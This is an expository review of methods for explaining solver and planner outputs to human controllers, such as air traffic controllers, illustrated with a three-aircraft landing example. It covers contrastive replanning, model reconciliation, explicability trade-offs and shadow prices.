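# Explaining the solutions of planning and optimisation algorithms to human controllers

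## What a solver gives a controller and what there is to explain

Airports, hospitals and delivery firms use programs called solvers to work out schedules, routes and allocations that are too large to work out by hand. A solver searches for an arrangement that meets stated conditions and scores well on a stated measure. Its output is called a solution, or a plan if it is a sequence of actions. In many of these settings one person, the controller, remains responsible for what happens next and can accept, change or reject the solution. The controller may be an air traffic controller, a dispatcher or an operating-room scheduler. Explanation methods are meant to help with this choice by showing the controller why the solver returned one solution and not another.

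Two terms describe what people tell a solver. The objective is the quantity it minimises or maximises, such as total delay. A constraint is a condition that every solution must meet, such as a minimum gap between two landings. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$\min f(x;\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in X(\theta),$$

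where $x$ stands for the decisions, $f$ for the objective, $\theta$ for the data (costs, capacities, times) and $X(\theta)$ for all the decisions that the constraints allow. Any $x$ in that set is a feasible solution. An optimal solution is a feasible one that no other feasible solution beats on the objective. Exact algorithms find an optimal solution, but on large scheduling and routing problems they often cannot finish in reasonable time. Practitioners then turn to heuristic algorithms, which quickly find a feasible solution that may not be the best.

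### Three aircraft and one runway

In a small example, aircraft A, B and C are approaching one runway and can land no earlier than minutes 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Landings must be at least 3 minutes apart. Each minute of delay adds a penalty of 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Of the six possible landing orders, the solver looks for the one with the lowest total penalty.

| Order | A lands | B lands | C lands | Total minutes of delay | Total cost |
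|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| ACB | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| BAC | 4 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| BCA | 7 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| CAB | 5 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| CBA | 8 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

In the order BCA, B lands on time, C waits 2 minutes at a cost of 4, and A waits 7 minutes at a cost of 7. The total cost is 11, the lowest of the six possible orders, so the solver returns BCA. The controller expected first come, first served, which is ABC and costs 14. BCA may well look like a mistake to that controller, because the aircraft that could land first lands last and the total delay rises from 6 minutes to 9. The controller can accept BCA, reject it in favour of ABC, or change it, for instance by swapping the last two aircraft to get BAC, which also costs 14.

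### Hours ahead and minutes ahead

The time a controller has for this choice varies widely. European flow management, which keeps traffic within the capacity of airports and airspace, works hours ahead. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes how EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, assigns departure times when too many flights are planned through the same airspace. Staff first limit the number of flights that can enter each hour. A limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours gives 112 slots about two minutes apart. An automatic system, CASA, then assigns flights to the slots with the aim of minimising delay across the network, and recalculates as new flight plans arrive. The airline and the departure tower receive a flight's slot two hours before the flight is due to leave its stand. A flow controller can still give the flight another slot by hand, but normally only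 after the parties agree.

A decision of this sort is strategic because it commits many interacting resources well before anyone acts on it. If one flight cancels, for example, others may move up. (The official usage in Pierre's manual is different. There, "strategic" flow management takes place at least seven days ahead, and everything on the day of operations is "tactical".) In September, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported on a recent US counterpart, SMART, which combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather. According to the FAA's release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, SMART recommends how to manage airspace and schedule flights. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reported that the agency had taken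 it nationwide by November.

A tactical decision takes seconds or minutes. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* describes software that warns a controller of conflicts between aircraft five to eight minutes before they would occur. Some versions also suggest a way out, such as turning one of the two aircraft 10 degrees to the right. This suggestion is an advisory, a solution that the controller sees as a recommendation. It involves a couple of aircraft and a few possible manoeuvres, and an experienced controller can picture most of them, whereas nobody can picture the ways of filling 112 slots.

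### How a solution differs from a label

Most research on explaining artificial intelligence has dealt with classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as scans with and without signs of cancer. A classifier learns its rule from examples and nobody writes the rule down, so researchers often explain a label by estimating which features of the input contributed to it. The starting point for explaining a solver looks much better, because people wrote its objective and constraints and can read them.

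Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, based their case for a new research field on this advantage, but also saw why it falls short. They observed that linear programming, which handles problems whose objective and constraints are all linear, is among the best understood tools in mathematics, yet its results are still hard to explain without an appeal to authority. One reason is how planning researchers write models. Fox and colleagues cite a maxim that a model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should describe what can be done and leave the choice to the solver. A controller could therefore read every line of the model and find no reason for any particular plan. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, similarly doubted that reasoning over explicit symbols is enough to make a system explainable.

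The reason for a solution is how it compares with the alternatives, but there are usually far too many to list. Three aircraft can land in 6 orders, ten in 3,628,800, and twenty in more than two quintillion. A list of influential inputs cannot replace the comparison. "B is the most expensive aircraft to delay" is true and sounds like a reason for BCA, but it is equally consistent with BAC, which costs 14. "A is the cheapest to delay" is consistent with CBA, which costs 20. Even together, these two facts leave out the separation rule and the earliest landing times, which also affect the costs.

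Otto and colleagues show that explaining a solver with a method made for classifiers can produce a false explanation. LIME, one popular method, changes the input slightly many times, watches the output and fits a simple formula to the results. Their example maximises $x_1 + x_2$ while keeping $4x_1 + 4.1x_2$ at or below 10. The best answer puts everything into $x_1$, because each unit of $x_2$ uses slightly more of the limited resource. If the coefficient 4.1 drops below 4, the best answer puts everything into $x_2$ instead. Separate linear formulas for the two quantities, fitted across that jump, blend the two answers and give $x_1$ as about 0.45 and $x_2$ as about 2.42. This exceeds the limit by 17%, so a controller who trusted the formulas would be studying an impossible solution. Their own method, CLEMO, addresses this by penalising formulas that break the constraints or imply different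 values for the objective.

Solvers that learn from data have some of the opacity of classifiers. In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that build routes and schedules step by step, and asked which kind of constraint drove each step. As a yardstick, Afifi searched for a small change to the data that flipped the decision but left the problem solvable, then noted which kind of constraint the change affected most. A standard attribution score picked the same kind in 75% of cases for delivery routes with time windows, but in only 35% for a problem of collecting prizes within a travel budget. Weighting the score by shadow prices (how much the best objective value changes when a constraint is relaxed by one small unit) raised agreement to 97% and 77%. On a factory scheduling problem, both versions agreed with the yardstick every time. These figures measure consistency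 between methods, because the yardstick is itself a calculation and no dispatcher judged whether the answers were useful.

A proof that a solution is optimal can fail to explain why the solver chose it, since several solutions may tie for best. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of optimal ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to prefer packings laid out in order of size and packings close to those of a greedy rule, which builds a solution one simple step at a time. A solver that breaks ties at random may therefore return a solution that is harder to understand than another equally good one.

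### Algorithm, model and solution

"Explain the solver" can mean at least three tasks, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes them.

An explanation of the algorithm describes the search. In the landing example, it might read: "Having found BCA at a cost of 11, the solver dropped both orders that begin with C, because B would then land at minute 5 or later and cost at least 12 by itself." This is correct and helps a programmer who suspects a bug, but it is mostly unhelpful to a controller. Fox and colleagues warn against retelling the algorithm's steps in plain language and against stating the obvious, as in "because it got me closer to the goal".

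An explanation of the model gives the objective, constraints and data that make the solution good, however the solver found it. An example is "Landings must be 3 minutes apart, and a minute costs three times as much for B as for A." Chakraborti and colleagues consider such explanations more useful to end users than accounts of the search.

An explanation of the solution describes what the solution does and how its parts depend on each other. For example, A waits seven minutes so that B can land on time and C loses only two. In longer plans such links can be hard to see. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to change its configuration. An engineer looking only at the afternoon would see no point in the step. Knowing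 a step's purpose does not explain why the planner preferred it to other steps that would have served the same purpose, and Fox and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

They break the second problem into questions that a user might put to a planner:

- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do something else that I would have done?
- Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?
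- Why can't you do that?
- Why do I need to replan now?
- Why do I not need to replan now?

When a controller asks "why BCA?" about a short plan, they usually seem to be asking a contrastive question, "why not ABC?" The X-MILP method in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) starts from the same situation. A user sees an optimal solution but had another in mind, and the method compares the two.

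Chakraborti and colleagues identify two possible gaps between person and planner that create the need for an answer. The person may have the same facts as the planner but lack the computing power to draw the conclusion. For example, a controller may know all three delay costs but not have done the six sums. Or the person may have a different picture of the problem. A controller who believes that every minute of delay costs the same for every aircraft will find that ABC totals 6 and BCA 9, and will be right to prefer ABC on that belief. More arithmetic will not change this controller's mind, because the controller needs to learn that the costs differ. Supplying such missing facts is known as model reconciliation.

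A simple enough rule, such as first come, first served, needs no separate explanation because anyone can apply it and check the result. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) reserves "interpretable" for models and algorithms that people can follow directly, and uses "explainability" for the justification of a specific solution. In the landing example, the interpretable rule gives a schedule with an objective value 3 higher than the optimum.

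### Who needs the explanation

The controller is not the only person with questions. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, distinguish four roles:

- The **model owner** designs or commissions the system and needs to know whether it captures the organisation's rules correctly. For the runway, this is whoever set the delay costs at 1, 3 and 2.
- The **operator** works with the solutions and asks about feasibility and robustness: "Will this route fail if traffic increases by 15%?" The controller has this role.
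- The **affected party** lives with the result and asks about fairness and about what would change it, as a nurse might ask "Why was I assigned this shift?" The airline that flies aircraft A, now seven minutes late, is in this position.
- The **oversight body**, such as a regulator or auditor, wants evidence of compliance: "Can you prove fairness constraints were enforced?"

Aydın and colleagues argue that operations research has mostly served the first role. Shadow prices and sensitivity reports suit people who know the theory but mean little to a driver who disputes a route. In their example of a better answer, a driver who expected Route A is told that the system chose Route B because of road construction on Route A. That explanation works because a single fact decides the route. The airline with aircraft A cannot get such a short answer because its delay follows from the costs and times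 of all three aircraft.

### When an explanation has helped

An explanation should help the operator decide correctly whether to accept or reject an advisory, and checking whether it does requires counting four outcomes. Accepting a right advisory is a hit, and rejecting a wrong one is a correct rejection. The errors are rejecting a right advisory and accepting a wrong one (overreliance). Suppose that aircraft A has a medical emergency that nobody has entered in the data. BCA is still the optimal solution to the problem the solver received, but a controller who accepts it makes an error.

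Studies often report how many advisories people accepted, but that number can be misleading. For example, a controller might receive 100 advisories, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the controller accepts 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones, so acceptance is 68% and 72 decisions are correct (60 correct acceptances and 12 correct rejections). With explanations that make every advisory sound convincing, the controller accepts 70 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Acceptance rises to 88%, but the number of correct decisions stays at 72, and correct rejections fall from 12 to 2. With more informative explanations, the same controller might accept 66 right ones and 2 wrong ones. Acceptance would again be 68%, but 84 decisions would be correct.

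Aydın and colleagues want researchers to measure how often people detect flawed recommendations, as well as their trust and satisfaction. To measure detection, experiments must include some flawed recommendations, and the researchers must know which ones.

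## Formal methods for explaining why one plan was chosen over another

When a controller asks "why not land A first?", the most direct way to answer is to have the solver find the best plan that lands A first and compare it with the original. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) develops this method in full. In model reconciliation, the system instead looks for the facts that the controller is missing.

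### Solving the problem again with the controller's alternative

Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into an added restriction, solve the restricted problem, and show the new plan beside the original. The question "why not A first?" becomes the restriction "A lands first", which leaves two of the six landing orders, ABC at a cost of 14 and ACB at 17. The solver returns ABC, which costs 3 more than the original solution, BCA, at 11. The comparison can also break down this difference. A no longer waits 7 minutes, which lowers the cost by 7, but B now lands 2 minutes late, which adds 6, and C waits 4 minutes instead of 2, which adds 4.

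In the formal version, $\Pi$ is the planning model, which contains the available actions and the particular problem: its objects, starting state, goal, time windows and measure of plan quality. A restriction $\phi$ is a property that a plan either has or lacks. The restricted model $\Pi \times \phi$ must satisfy

$$\pi' \text{ is a plan for } \Pi \times \phi \;\Rightarrow\; \pi' \text{ is a plan for } \Pi \text{ and has property } \phi.$$

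Krarup and colleagues call the restricted model an HModel, for "hypothetical", and its plan an HPlan. A restriction can only remove plans, so if the solver always finds the best plan, the HPlan can never be better than the original. The definition requires every plan the HModel allows to have the property, but it doesn't require the HModel to keep every original plan that has it. Losing some of those plans could make the controller's alternative look worse than it really is.

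The solver itself needs no changes, because the restriction goes into the model. To force an action into the plan, Krarup and colleagues invent a fact that only this action makes true and add it to the goal. To confine an action to a time window, they give it a precondition that holds only during the window. The usual planner solves the altered model, and a separate program checks the new plan against the original model. After collecting questions that people asked about plans, they wrote translations for seven kinds of restriction:

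- An action missing from the plan must appear in it.
- An action in the plan must not appear.
- A different action must replace the chosen one at a given point, with everything before that point fixed.
- One action must come before (or after) another.
- An action may happen only within a given time window.
- An action must happen at some time within a given window.
- An action must happen earlier or later than it did, by at least a given amount.

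"Why not A first?" combines two ordering restrictions, A before B and A before C.

Their main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets between shelves. The planner's solution takes 20 minutes. A user might wonder why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet when he passes it early on. If the plan has to include that action, the job takes 23.5 minutes. Or a user might think that Tom prepares one of the shelves too early. If Tom has to wait at least eight minutes longer before doing this, the job finishes 7.5 minutes later, because Tom is then in Jerry's way.

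A restricted plan can fit the wording of a question without addressing what the user wanted to know. When the question was why Tom does not prepare a certain other shelf, the planner returned a 23-minute plan in which Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to the goal, which produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on the shelf and immediately picks it up again. A user who had a sensible purpose in mind for that shelf would learn little from either plan.

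Users can combine restrictions. A controller might accept that landing A first costs 14 but object to C's 4-minute wait, and add that C may wait at most 2 minutes. Only ACB meets both restrictions, and the cost rises to 17. Krarup and colleagues see this as a negotiation, which may end with the user accepting the original plan, adopting one of the alternatives or rejecting them all. A restriction can also make up for missing data. If A has a medical emergency that nobody has entered, the restriction "A must land first" gives the controller ABC, the cheapest order in which A lands first.

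Each answer requires running the planner again, so speed matters. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 problems from planning competitions, the largest with 270 literals (basic facts in the problem's description). The planner had three minutes for most problems and six for the slowest, and it failed to find a plan for 86 questions. For each of the 12 problems, the median question took less than 4 seconds longer than the original problem, although individual questions ranged from 245 seconds faster to 117 seconds slower. In a second test, they added the restrictions from up to 12 random questions to each of 30 problems, with a limit of five minutes. The planner still solved 20 of the problems with all 12 restrictions.

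Some of the restricted plans were better than the originals, because the planner in these tests, POPF, does not guarantee the best plan. On one problem of trucking and stacking crates, adding a random restriction shortened the plan from 256 time units to about 171. With a heuristic solver, a result that your alternative is 3 units worse therefore means only that the solver found no better plan for that alternative in the time it had.

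The method relies on the controller to name an alternative, and a poor choice gives a misleading answer. Suppose the solver had mistakenly returned ABC. A controller who asked "why not C first?" would learn that the best order starting with C costs 20, so ABC would look sound at 14. The controller could find the better order, BCA, only by asking a question that allowed B to land first. Users need to specify only one feature of an alternative, but they have to express it in the model's vocabulary. "Why does this pallet take so long to arrive?" has no direct translation in Krarup and colleagues' system because the modelling language cannot limit the time between two actions, so the user has to approximate the question with a series of narrower ones.

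The comparison also uses the solver's own figures. A controller who counts every minute of delay equally can tell from the costs, 14 and 11, that there is a disagreement with the solver, but not what it is about.

### Correcting the controller's picture of the problem

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems justified plans only in terms of the planner's own model, which does not help a person who has a different model in mind. They proposed looking for the differences between the two models.

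They treat a model as a set of separate facts about the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. Let $M^R$ be the planner's model and $M^H$ the person's. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost that any plan has in $M$. The plan that needs explaining, $\pi^*$, is optimal in $M^R$. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of corrections to $M^H$, all of which must agree with $M^R$. The shortest complete explanation solves

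$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H + \mathcal{E}) = C^*_{M^H + \mathcal{E}}.$$

An explanation is the shortest list of corrections to the person's understanding of the problem after which the planner's best plan is also optimal according to that understanding. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same definition but doesn't require the list to be the shortest.

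In the landing example, the controller believes that a minute of delay costs 1 for every aircraft. The true costs are 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so the controller's model is wrong about two facts, the costs for B and C. The table gives the cost the controller would calculate for each landing order before and after hearing these facts.

| Order | All delays cost 1 | After hearing that B costs 3 | After hearing that C costs 2 | After hearing both |
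|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| ACB | 6 | 16 | 7 | 17 |
| BAC | 9 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| BCA | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| CAB | 12 | 26 | 12 | 26 |
| CBA | 12 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

Telling the controller only about C does not justify BCA, because ACB then looks best, with a cost of 7. If the controller is told only about B, BCA and BAC tie for the lowest cost in that column, at 9. The definition counts a tie as optimal, so the shortest explanation is the single fact that B's delay costs 3 per minute.

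This explanation is rather weak. The controller now thinks that BAC is just as good as BCA and might swap the last two aircraft for convenience, when BAC is worse, with an objective value of 14. Both facts are needed to make BCA the only best order.

A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who knows none of these rules will wonder why it tucks in its arm, and "moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain the plan. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to lack a step that lowers it. They call an explanation monotonic if no further true fact about the model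 can overturn it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. In the landing example, the single fact about B is already monotonic, because BCA is still the best order after the controller learns about C.

To test the search, Chakraborti and colleagues made artificial "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the two models, the shortest explanations contained two or three facts and the monotonic ones three to five. In a logistics problem with five differences, the explanations contained four or five facts, leaving out at most one difference.

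The search takes much longer as the number of differences grows. On four block-stacking problems, it took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten. Ten differences can combine into 1,024 possible models, and the program has to solve a planning problem to test each one. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* shows that the decision version of finding a shortest explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Problems in this class have the form "is there a choice that survives every possible challenge?" Here the choice is a set of facts, and the challenges are plans that might still look better.

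### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

A planner can avoid a long explanation by returning a plan closer to what the person expects. Planning researchers call such a plan explicable. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. Their algorithm, MEGA, minimises

$$|\mathcal{E}| + \alpha \left( C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R} \right),$$

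where the plan $\pi$ must work in the planner's model and be optimal in the person's model after the explanation. The first term counts the facts in the explanation. The second is the extra cost of departing from the planner's best plan, and the designer sets the weight $\alpha$.

For the controller who thinks that all delays cost 1, the solver has two relevant options. It can return ABC with no explanation, which scores $3\alpha$ because ABC costs 3 more than the optimum, or BCA with the fact about B, which scores 1. If $\alpha$ is below one third, ABC has the lower score, so the solver returns it. The controller then gets the expected order, has no reason to ask anything, and never learns that a lower-cost order exists.

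Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati demonstrated the trade-off between a plan's cost and the amount of explanation it needs with a search-and-rescue robot whose supervisor has an out-of-date map of a damaged building. With a low $\alpha$, the robot clears rubble from a corridor and has to explain only one change to the map. With a high $\alpha$, it takes an easier route through collapsed walls and has to explain three. In the maps they prepared for a study with people, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact, and plans that needed no explanation cost 16, nearly three times as much as the best plans. On two standard planning domains, the computation took between 1 and 45 seconds with two model differences, and between 53 seconds and an hour and a half with ten.

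MEGA treats the length of an explanation as a burden on the machine, for example when a rover has little bandwidth. It does not account for how hard the facts or the plan are for the person to follow. For a controller under time pressure, that effort is probably the larger burden, and it is harder to quantify.

### Refuting the alternative that the user has in mind

A complete explanation has to defend the plan against every alternative, including many that the person never considered. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR-X*, built a planning assistant that combines reconciliation with contrastive questions. The user enters some steps they expected to see, with an order if it matters, and the system looks for the smallest set of corrections that deals with plans containing those steps. If $\hat\Pi^H$ is the set of plans that the user expects, the definition is

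$$\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi', M^H + \mathcal{E}) \ge C^*_{M^R} \;\text{ for every } \pi' \in \hat\Pi^H.$$

For the question "why not A first?", this definition requires more than the shortest complete explanation did. The alternatives are ABC and ACB, and the controller must estimate the cost of each to be at least 11, the true cost of BCA. A controller told only about B would estimate ABC at 10, so the definition requires both facts. This is stricter than necessary for comparing ABC with BCA, because the same controller would already estimate BCA at 9.

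RADAR-X itself implements a narrower version for alternatives that cannot work. In its example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and then address the press. In the planner's model, the press picks up the news from the post, so a separate address can't follow it. The system displays this conflict. It doesn't mention that the two kinds of engine can't go out together either, because one conflict is enough to rule out the chief's proposal. The chief may therefore drop the press address, try again and run into the second conflict.

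If the alternative would work but has a higher plan cost, RADAR-X reports the difference and lets the user insist on the alternative. Valmeekam and colleagues did not want the system to forbid such a plan, because an expert might prefer it for reasons outside the model. They also treat the rejected steps as clues to what the user wants, and offer three ways to revise the plan. The system can find a plan that keeps as many of the steps as possible, show the groups of steps that conflict and ask the user to give one up, or list the largest combinations that work and let the user pick.

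In the fire example, generating an explanation took 51 seconds, and finding either all the conflicts or all the workable combinations took about 30 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this acceptable for missions where people deliberate before they decide. A flow manager working hours ahead could also wait that long, but a controller with a conflict five to eight minutes away could hardly spend nearly a minute waiting for an explanation.

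### Trade-offs between objectives

All these methods rank plans by a single cost, but controllers often care about several quantities at once. In the landing example, these could be total minutes of delay and weighted cost. ABC has 6 minutes of delay and a cost of 14, and BCA has 9 minutes and a cost of 11. Every other order is at least as bad as ABC on both measures, so the choice is whether to accept 3 more minutes of delay for a cost that is 3 lower. If every minute of total delay carried an extra charge of $w$, ABC would cost $14 + 6w$ and BCA would cost $11 + 9w$, so BCA is better when $w$ is below 1. This shows the controller that choosing BCA depends on judging $w$ to be below 1, and a controller who thinks it is higher has a reason to reject BCA.

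The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes a method by Eifler and colleagues that uses no weights. Users define properties that a plan either has or lacks, and the system works out which properties entail others. Suppose a controller asks why A waits so long. Only the order BCA lands B on time and keeps C's delay to 2 minutes, so any plan that does both makes A wait 7 minutes. Total delay stays at 6 minutes only if A lands first, which makes B late.

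Krarup and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which answers with one specific plan. A statement such as "if A lands first, B is late" covers every plan with A first, so it does not depend on which of them the solver found. It also shows the controller what they would have to give up. However, somebody has to define useful properties beforehand, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties can be combined in 1,024 ways.

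### Leaving out detail

For problems too large to understand in full, the survey describes methods that look for a simpler version in which the user's alternative still fails, and explain the failure there. The simplification has to make the problem easier to solve, for instance by dropping constraints, so that an alternative that fails in the simpler version must also fail in the full one.

Suppose the controller asks why A can't land first with B still on time. The solver can drop C. If A lands at minute 0, the 3-minute separation means B can't land until minute 3, but B was due at minute 1. So the request is impossible whatever happens to C, and the controller can check this with one subtraction, even with twenty aircraft in the queue.

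Questions about cost usually need more of the detail. Without C, landing A first has a cost of only 6, from B's delay, which does not show that it is worse than BCA at 11. The solver has to restore C to compare them correctly. Methods of this kind can start with a very simple version of the problem and restore detail until the alternative fails. In work that Krarup and colleagues summarise, Sreedharan and others relax an unsolvable problem until it has a solution. They then look for a milestone that every solution of the relaxed problem must pass, but that becomes unreachable when some of the detail is restored. This produces statements such as "B cannot land before minute 3".

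Abstraction helps most when a controller knows the facts but can't do the calculation. The original form of model reconciliation assumes that a person with the right facts can find the best plan as well as the planner can. This assumption is reasonable with three aircraft but not with ten. The survey uses the term "inference reconciliation" for help with the calculation, and lists abstraction and dialogue about specific alternatives as the two main ways to provide it.

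### Plans that involve continuous change

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) extends the method of restricting the problem and solving it again to hybrid systems, in which quantities such as speed, fuel or battery charge change continuously between actions. Sarwar tested it on three small domains: a car that must cover a set distance and end at rest, a generator that needs refuelling while it runs, and a solar-powered planetary lander. The tests put eight kinds of question to three planners, with limits of one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory. When a planner found an alternative plan or established that there was none, it took between 0.02 seconds and about four minutes. Many runs hit the limits, and two planners could not solve the generator problem even without a question.

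As in Krarup and colleagues' tests, a question sometimes showed that the original plan was poor. One planner's solution for the car took 32 time units, but when a question required one action to come later, the same planner found a plan that took 18.

Hybrid systems also make a planner's failure hard to interpret, because no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a plan exists. If the planner returns nothing, the user's alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have failed to find a plan that exists. When a question ruled out one of the car's actions, one planner ran out of resources while the other two reported that no plan existed. The first planner's result alone would not have shown that the alternative was in fact impossible.

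Sarwar loosens the rules of the system slightly, so that everything possible before remains possible, and then checks whether the goal is reachable within a fixed number of steps. If it is unreachable under the looser rules, it is also unreachable under the real ones. For two of three questions about the car, this took less than 10 seconds with a limit of 20 steps. For the third, it took more than an hour with a limit of 13 steps, and with a higher limit it had not finished after 48 hours. Such a proof does not rule out plans longer than the limit. It also doesn't give the user a reason, so Sarwar adapted model reconciliation to problems without a solution. That method uses irreducible infeasible subsets, which are sets of constraints that no plan can satisfy in full, but that some plan can satisfy if any one constraint is dropped.

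### Working out what the user believes

Contrastive methods need no record of the user's beliefs. Krarup and colleagues stress that although the user's questions may reveal something about how they see the problem, the planner does not need this information. Model reconciliation requires an estimate of the user's beliefs, and in their original paper Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner already had the user's model, written in the same language as its own.

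A wrong estimate of the controller's beliefs can make the explanation useless. Suppose the estimate is that the controller puts the penalty for every delay at 1 per minute, so the explanation corrects only the penalty for B, to 3. If the controller wrongly believes that the penalty for A is 2, they will now calculate a total of 10 for ABC and 16 for BCA, and will have good reason to reject BCA because the explanation didn't correct their mistake about A.

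One response is to give an explanation that holds for a whole set of models the user might have. Krarup and colleagues mention later work by Sreedharan on this. If the controller may believe either that all delays cost 1 or that A costs 2 and the others 1, the explanation should state that A costs 1 and B costs 3. BCA is then tied for best in both cases. This makes the explanation longer, and the controller may already know part of it. At the extreme, RADAR-X can assume that the user knows nothing about the task.

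Recent work in robotics uses language models to identify where the user's understanding differs from the robot's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that assuming a known mental model is unrealistic in robotics, because people find it cumbersome to state everything they believe. Its system gives a language model the user's question and the robot's data, and the language model predicts the difference. This lets the system explain disagreements about the current state of the world, such as where an object is, as well as disagreements about whether a plan is optimal. But the prediction is an estimate, and it can be wrong in the same way as the assumption about A's delay cost.

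In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021) extended model reconciliation beyond planning by reformulating it for general collections of logical statements. Another extension, *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), gives a logical account that connects contrastive explanations with corrections to what a person knows.

The original method corrects only the person's model, which is appropriate if the planner's model is right. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that neither side is likely to have a complete model, and proposes a dialogue in which either can correct the other. If the controller knows about a medical emergency aboard A that is missing from the solver's model, the solver's model needs correcting. Giving the controller more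 information about delay costs would only strengthen the case for the wrong landing order.

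## Formal methods for explaining the results of mathematical optimisation

Planning researchers mostly explain a solution by comparing plans or by correcting the controller's understanding of the problem. Operations researchers, who treat scheduling and allocation as mathematical optimisation, can also derive explanations from the mathematics. For linear problems the standard tool is duality, which measures how much the optimal value would change with a small change in each constraint and gives a short proof that no other solution is better.

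### Shadow prices

Suppose a cargo aircraft can carry 4 tonnes and has refrigerated space for 3 tonnes. Refrigerated cargo earns 3 per tonne and ordinary cargo earns 2. If $x$ is the weight of refrigerated cargo and $y$ the weight of ordinary cargo, the problem is

$$\max 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4, \quad x \le 3, \quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The solver returns $x = 3$ and $y = 1$, which earns 11. A dispatcher can check that no other load earns more:

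$$3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + 1 \cdot x \le 2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 3 = 11.$$

The multipliers 2 and 1 are the shadow prices of the weight limit and the refrigerated space. They solve a second linear problem, called the dual, which looks for the lowest ceiling that a sum of this kind can prove:

$$\min 4u + 3v \quad \text{subject to} \quad u + v \ge 3, \quad u \ge 2, \quad u, v \ge 0.$$

Whenever a linear problem has an optimal solution, its dual has the same optimal value, so such a proof always exists.

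The shadow prices show the dispatcher how much more the flight would earn with one more tonne of each capacity. One more tonne of weight capacity would earn 2, because the refrigerated space is full and the extra cargo would have to be ordinary. One more tonne of refrigerated space would earn only 1, because a refrigerated tonne would replace an ordinary one. The prices also show why the solver leaves some cargo behind. Mail that earned 1.5 per tonne would take up weight capacity worth 2 per tonne, so the solver would load none of it.

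These figures hold only for limited changes. Two more tonnes of refrigerated space would earn only 1 in total, because after the first extra tonne the whole load is refrigerated and the aircraft is full.

Shadow prices work less well for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the cargo comes in two sealed crates, a refrigerated one that weighs 3 tonnes and earns 9, and an ordinary one that weighs 2 tonnes and earns 4. Together they weigh 5 tonnes, which exceeds the capacity, so the solver loads only the refrigerated crate. Half a tonne of extra capacity would earn nothing, and a full tonne would earn 4. A solver can still calculate a price by treating the crates as divisible, but the result, 2 per tonne, is wrong for both increases.

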